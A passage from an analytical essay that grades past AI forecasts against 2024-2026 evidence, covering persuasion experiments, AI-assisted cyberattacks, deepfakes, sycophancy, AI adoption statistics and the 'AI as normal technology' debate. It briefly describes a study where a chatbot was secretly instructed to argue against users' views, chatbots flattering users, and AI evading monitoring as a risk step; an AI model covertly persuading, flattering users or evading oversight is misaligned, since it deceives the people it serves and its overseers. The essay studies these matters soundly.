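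Experiments, meanwhile, show that AI is extremely persuasive once someone is talking to it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI competed with champion debaters and professional canvassers over nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI was more persuasive, and it raised nearly three times as much for charity as the canvassers did. Its advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

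In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The experiments largely support the prediction about capability. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what persuasive AI does in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, they secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants had a normal chatbot, and at the end of eight weeks some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

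| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% range for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The hidden arguments had little effect partly because they seldom came up. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, and the share reached 60%. If the arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the effect on those who did was about 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

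The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks. A one-point shift could decide a close election if a popular chatbot produced it nationwide, though the results of this experiment are also consistent with no shift.

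Campaigns that want open conversations must find people willing to have them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that tried AI text messages. In one, according to Tadepalli, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If everyone who replied had moved as much as the people in the experiment (21 points), support among the targeted voters would have risen by about 0.4 points (0.017 × 21). If only those who had long conversations had moved that much, support would have risen by less than 0.1 points.

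### Cheaper cyberattacks

The 2018 report has done better on cyberattacks. On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses, although software companies were finding and fixing far more of them. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. That rise began before Horne's warning, so he was partly describing what was already happening.

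The attackers combine cheap open models with software that security teams designed to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that this software works faster than human attackers without such tools, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from failure and costs little to run. But the agency also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

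This is close to what Brundage and colleagues meant by the expansion of existing threats. If the rise since September 2026 counts as that expansion, it came about three and a half years after their five-year period ended. They also expected AI attacks to be finely targeted and hard to trace. Current attacks are easy to detect because they involve so many attempts, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

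The agency gave no figure for the rise, so nobody can compare its size with a forecast. The finding that the attacks aren't novel may also soon be out of date. It describes what typical attackers do with cheap models, while NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, is about the most advanced models.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, or by late 2028. Graders should agree now on what would count as such an attack, because the warning could cover both a failed attempt to break into a water company's network, which is almost certain to happen by then, and a regional power cut caused by AI, which is far less likely.

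### Did early writers miss the common harms?

The texts only partly support the view that risk writers neglect everyday harms. People who hold this view usually mention sexual deepfakes, fraud, emotional dependence on chatbots and chatbots that flatter their users.

Fraud was not missed. Brundage and colleagues discussed phishing at length and described voice imitation, conversations with ransomware victims and fake video calls.

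The 2018 report also mentions sexual deepfakes, in a single paragraph about face-swapped "adult videos" that had begun to circulate in late 2017. It treats them as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and as an example of how websites can slow the spread of a tool. It does not discuss the harm to the women shown, although its definition of malicious use includes attacks on individuals. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly double the number it had found less than a year before, and 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. Kapoor and Narayanan also name nonconsensual sexual images as a real danger of AI, separate from political misinformation. The report made an error of emphasis, because it mentioned the most common harmful use of deepfakes but gave far more space to politics.

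The report covered only deliberate attacks, so it left out emotional dependence. It described chatbots that win people's trust as a tool for criminals. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, had raised the problem long before. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA and wrote a book in 1976 partly for that reason. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also featured AI companions prominently. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. However, OpenAI chose the definition, and attachment isn't always harmful.

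Flattery by AI systems was only partly predicted. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra described "sycophants", AI systems that learn in training to do whatever earns human approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it praised users excessively, even for bad ideas. Cotra had identified the cause, but she was mainly worried about powerful systems hiding problems from the people supervising them, rather than a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions.

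For each of these four harms, at least one writer had described it or its cause before it became common. This weakens the evidence for the fourth suspected pattern, that forecasters miss everyday uses. The clearest failing is that a prominent report on malicious use included little about a harm that was already happening.

### Why quiet years tell us so little

None of these methods works for forecasts of a global catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no record of successes and failures to compare with the stated probabilities. People can only ever grade forecasts of human extinction while it has not happened, because nobody would survive to grade them afterwards.

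Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Four years then pass quietly. The chance of this was

0.99^4 ≈ 0.961 for the first forecaster,

0.999^4 ≈ 0.996 for the second.

The quiet years favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.996 / 0.961 ≈ 1.04. Someone who started with equal credence in both forecasters should now give the second about 51%. It would take around 77 quiet years to favour the second forecaster by two to one, and around 330 to reach twenty to one.

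A forecaster who had put the risk at 50% a year would have given four quiet years only a 6% chance, so those years would count against the forecast by about 16 to 1. Quiet years can therefore discredit forecasts of imminent disaster but not forecasts of a low annual risk. But a catastrophe within the four years would have favoured the forecaster who said 1% by almost ten to one.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. Most people who worry about an AI catastrophe expect the risk to grow as AI becomes more capable, and some of them would have put it close to zero in 2022. On their view, the years since then without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence against a future one. It is more useful to check the earlier steps in their argument, such as whether AI speeds up AI research or learns to evade monitoring. Evidence that these steps are happening makes the argument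 more credible, but an auditor still can't check the final probability.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A predicted harm may also fail to occur because people acted on the warning. Brundage and colleagues described the attacks to expect "if adequate defenses are not developed", so good defences would have prevented the attacks in their examples without proving the forecast wrong.

The usual example is the Year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 to $600 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

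The year-2000 fault was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, and by 1997 a Michigan grocer was suing the supplier of its tills because they crashed on credit cards that expired in 2000. Repairs missed some faults. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages in early 2000 and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

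Whether the repairs prevented a disaster is less clear. Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and Britain but also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the money was wasted and that fixing faults as they appeared would often have been enough. But countries that did little relied less on computers and benefited from software that American suppliers had already repaired. The warnings probably prevented many ordinary failures, but the predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated.

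The same kinds of evidence can help show whether precautions prevented predicted harms from AI. GPT-2 is the easiest case because OpenAI stopped withholding the full model in November 2019. If withholding it had prevented a wave of misinformation, that wave should have followed the release, but it didn't.

Prevention is a poor explanation for AI's small effect on the 2024 elections. The warnings did lead to action. American regulators fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many questions about the election. But anyone could still download an open model or edit a video by hand, and campaigns used AI far more in 2026, again with no visible effect on the results.

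A comparison should soon be possible for cyberattacks. If the NCSC is right that good practice stops nearly all current attacks, organisations that follow its advice should suffer far fewer break-ins than similar ones that don't. If incidents then fall as more organisations improve their security, the warning will have worked, even though the predicted wave of attacks will look exaggerated in hindsight.

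*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, warns that alarmist claims could themselves do harm by lowering people's trust in democracy and drawing attention away from other harms. When the warning is of a global catastrophe, researchers can't compare a world that acted on it with one that ignored it, because there is only one world. At best, writers can state in advance what they expect to see if people act on the warning and what they expect if they don't.

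## Whether lessons from other technologies apply to AI

Most technologies took decades to change how people work, but AI may differ from them enough to make their history a poor guide. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who studied the 78 election deepfakes, expect AI to follow roughly the course of electricity or the internet. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, expects AI to change the world much faster. The two sides have been arguing since 2025, and both forecasts can be partly tested against events up to late 2026.

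### Why AI might take decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates three processes that people often lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and organisations then adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan used programming as an example. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. People who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and the last stage would be a world in which everyone has highly personalised software.

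Each process has its own speed. Since AI helps or harms people mainly when they use it, faster invention doesn't automatically bring faster effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical formulas, and none used modern language-model methods. One reason is caution about errors. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical records company Epic, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators of medical devices and other high-risk products slow adoption further.

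Danger also slows product development. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned within hours to beat every human at chess by playing against itself. Developers of driverless cars also improved their software by letting it practise, but they needed more than two decades because they could put a car in harder traffic only after it had proved safe in easier traffic. Learning about medicines or economic policy also requires experiments on people, and societies limit how much anyone can speed these up.

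Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that large economic and social effects from AI will take decades. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities. They still think AI could eventually automate most mental work, much as the industrial revolution automated most physical work.

### The reply

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that hospitals and courts are poor guides to how quickly AI will spread, because the boldest users determine the speed. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, yet millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to buy a sepsis tool, and in one survey 76% said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project thinks this happened because a chatbot, much like an assistant, can fit into almost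 any job without a long installation or special training.

Its scenario also depends on only a few adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If they automate AI research, which the group expected within two to ten years, the resulting systems could help remove the other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut bureaucratic requirements.

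Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of these points in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Their main objection was that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can give millions of people access to a product overnight without changing how they work. Most doctors report using AI in surveys, but that includes using it to transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

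They also argued that ChatGPT's early growth had slowed, from 100 million users to only 200 million a year later. This example is now out of date, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. But the number of users doesn't show how much they rely on it, so the distinction between access and real use is still valid.

The two groups then set out where they agree in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both think AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can match the best people at virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They disagree mainly about whether a company can build such a system in its laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take long experience of the outside world, and they expect people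 to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both groups predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so if mathematics counts as science, the prediction was wrong within a year.

Another prediction is at least in doubt. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but Hackenburg and colleagues then found that AI beat professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Donating leaves people with less money, though many donors would deny that it is against their interests.

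### Prices, users and revenue

The price of AI of a fixed quality has fallen much faster than the price of solar panels. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a benchmark of exam questions. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of about 280 in 23 months, or 19 per year. Solar panel prices have historically fallen about 10% a year, and at that rate they would take more than 50 years to fall as far.

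Customers' bills don't fall nearly as fast as prices, because people switch to better models and give them longer tasks. The price record also isn't evidence that AI forecasters underestimated how much prices would fall, because they rarely predicted prices.

The best data on use come from a regular survey of American adults aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The figures in the table are from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the survey's series on use outside work and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

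| Measure | Earlier | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% |
| Adults who use it outside work | 45.9% (spring 2025) | 54.8% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (summer 2024) | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people use it | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saves, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% |

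At the end of 2025, people were using AI in 5.7% of working hours. That share is still small, but most forecasters had underestimated it. Todd notes that they had expected 4%, which would have meant no growth in a year.

The median expert on the LEAP forecasting panel expected the share to reach 18% in 2030. If the share keeps growing by the same percentage each year as it has since late 2024, it will be about 20% by mid-2030. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be about 12%. The panel's forecast therefore implies that growth will keep compounding, as it does early in the spread of most successful technologies.

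Each side can find support in the detailed survey results. The St. Louis Fed reports that the share of workers using AI is at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations, but at least 50% for fewer than 3% of job tasks. Researchers had predicted from the work medical secretaries do that 61% of them would use AI, but only 16.8% do. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably explain much of this gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share, and so do 75.7% of people who repair computers and office machines. Workers who can decide how to do their jobs have found uses nobody had predicted, which fits the AI Futures Project's account and the suspicion that forecasters miss everyday uses.

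The choice of measure can also make adoption look fast or slow. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. The 78% figure is much higher than the 18% figure partly because large firms, which employ more people, adopt AI more often. Even firms that have adopted AI may use it little. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that in a May 2026 survey of businesses in several central states, 34% said a small share of their staff used AI regularly and another 25% were still testing it.

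Revenue is the strongest evidence for rapid adoption. AI 2027, which many readers considered extreme, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year by then. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year in July, but that is still less than 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by July 2029, more than 2% of today's world output. A technology growing at that rate can look economically insignificant until shortly before it becomes very important.

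### Why GDP has barely moved

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he answered that it has been normal for the economy so far. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Todd also found no large effects on output or jobs by October.

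In the survey figures, the share of working hours that AI saves rose by 0.6 percentage points in a little over a year and a half. Even if workers spent every saved hour producing more, that would add 0.3 to 0.4 points a year to output. American productivity normally grows by 1 to 2% a year, and its growth varies by more than 0.4 points from year to year, so economists would have trouble detecting the gain.

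Other estimates are higher. The economist Christos Makridis calculates that the rise in frequent AI use between mid-2024 and late 2025 corresponds to a 1.4 to 2.8% increase in output. That would be a large effect for such a short period, but workers and firms that were already doing well may have adopted AI sooner. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that spending on AI added 0.4 points to American GDP in 2025, but building data centres counts towards GDP whether or not using them makes anyone more productive.

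The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) offers two explanations for the flat figures, and the data so far fit both. AI may bring only modest gains even once everyone uses it, because it helps with a limited share of the economy's work. Or the gains may be large but delayed, because firms are still reorganising.

The absence of a large effect from AI by 2026 is hardly evidence for either side of the wider argument, since neither expected one by then. In a joint statement of November 2025, AI 2027 agreed that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs.

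### More code, less extra software

Programming is a better test because AI has advanced furthest there and researchers can count both the work and the finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

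*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that the extra code is simply bad. But the firm had told developers to raise the same number that the researchers counted, so some may have split their work into smaller pieces.

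A simple formula shows how a huge gain in coding can become a small gain in software. If coding takes up a share *f* of the work behind each release, and AI makes it *s* times as fast while everything else stays the same, the number of releases rises by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

A rise of 180% means *s* = 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, releases increase by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30, which matches the 30% rise in the study. This only illustrates the mechanism, because the 36% was chosen to fit that result and 180% was the largest effect the researchers found. With that share, releases would rise by only 56% even if AI wrote code instantly, because people would still have to decide what to build and then review and test the code.

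This is the kind of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI could also learn to review and test, which would shrink the 64% that has stayed the same. But the download figures suggest a limit that better AI would not remove so easily, since people have only so much time to try new software.

### Three reasons AI might be different

One reason to discount the older record is that AI is software. Albright's panel, Kott and Perconti's graders and Mullins's analysts all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than the rest. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and its users already own the phones and computers it runs on, whereas the Picturephone required new equipment. The rapid fall in AI prices also resembles the trends that Albright credits for computing's success.

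Forecasts about AI have not been especially accurate. Simon expected a computer to become chess champion thirty years before one did, and researchers surveyed in 2024 expected AI to produce a famous proof 28 years later than it did. Predicting that a program will do something no program has done may also be harder than predicting that existing computers will become more common. When AI designs drugs or drives cars, its effects also depend on clinical trials and roads.

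More radically, AI can speed up its own development. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that this has begun, though the effect on overall progress may be as small as 10%. No earlier technology did research on how to improve itself, so the 45-year average lag between invention and adoption is based entirely on technologies that improved only as fast as human researchers could improve them.

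Bottlenecks are the best objection here too. By the formula above, a lab that used AI to do half of its research work instantly would progress only twice as fast, and one that automated 90% would progress ten times as fast, because the remaining human work sets the limit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI is improving much faster on tasks with answers that are easy to check than on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This directly tests whether AI can replace a researcher, but AI can speed up research considerably without writing a good paper by itself. The result also applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

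Computing is also a partial precedent. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and that feedback helped make computing cheap, but offices still took many years to reorganise around computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have come to take this possibility more seriously. Their 2025 essay hardly discussed self-improving AI, because they thought better designs could not remove obstacles in the outside world. Later that year they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if AI learned to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the thesis "unless and until" something like self-improvement causes a sudden break. The qualification is reasonable, but it makes the thesis compatible with forecasts that include such a break, as long as they do not claim it is likely soon.

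The AI Futures Project's remaining argument is that AI companies can use AI internally before the rest of society adopts it, without having to persuade a hospital board or wait for a regulator. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while surveys of workers and firms showed little change, and people relying on those surveys would learn of the speedup late.

In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan objected that people pay too much attention to AI companies and too little to all the other companies that have to use AI. Those companies can change only as fast as people change their habits and managers find new ways of doing business. This is a strong objection when it comes to economic effects, because a lab's model, however good, doesn't change how an insurer handles claims until the insurer uses it.

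The argument that slow adoption will limit AI's effects is much weaker for some risks. The United States built the atomic bomb in a secret programme and used it within weeks of the first test, and the bomb changed world politics without commercial adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar point about misuse, writing in a May 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks that autumn, while most firms were still experimenting with AI, supports this. Kapoor and Narayanan expect defences spread across society, rather than slow adoption, to contain such risks.

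### Choosing a reference class

Anyone who uses past forecasts to judge a new one has to decide which past forecasts count as similar. Choosing this group, which statisticians call a reference class, can matter more than any other step.

Suppose someone predicts in 2026 that AI will do most of the bookkeeping in American companies by 2036. Albright's panel judged about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts correct across all technologies, and about 80% of those in computing and communication. The prediction therefore starts out slightly less likely than not if we compare it with all the forecasts, but very likely if we compare it only with those in computing and communication.

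The estimate should then change with further evidence. One way to update it is to convert the probability to odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and multiply them by the strength of the evidence. The starting odds are 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.8 for all technologies and 0.80/0.20 = 4 for computing. If the evidence is three times as likely to appear when such a prediction will come true as when it won't, the odds triple.

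| Reference class | Starting probability | After evidence in favour (3 to 1) | After evidence against (3 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 45% | 71% | 21% |
| Computing and communication | 80% | 92% | 57% |

Someone who starts from the success rate of computing predictions will still think a prediction more likely than not to come true after seeing fairly strong evidence against it. Someone who starts from the rate for all technologies needs evidence nearly five times as likely if the prediction succeeds as if it fails just to reach the computing rate.

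The 80% figure is uncertain. If it came from 16 correct forecasts out of 20, which is only a guess, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92% because of chance alone. The real range is wider because some forecasts on the list are linked.

The prediction about bookkeeping may not belong with most of the computing forecasts, because software taking over most of the work would be an economic effect. The prediction assumes that AI will be capable of the work, that companies will trust it, and that they will reorganise their accounts departments within ten years. The three science fiction writers in Arb's audit were less accurate about economic and cultural effects than about what technology could do. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario may show the same difference. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, he conceded that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction,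 though those about the technology were remarkably good.

If the evidence favoured the prediction by 50 to 1, the two starting points would lead to 98% and more than 99%, so the choice of reference class would hardly matter. In mathematics and programming, there is now so much direct evidence of what AI can do that past forecasts about hibernation and Moon bases add almost nothing. Those forecasts are still useful for predicting how quickly companies will reorganise, because evidence from AI itself covers only a few years.
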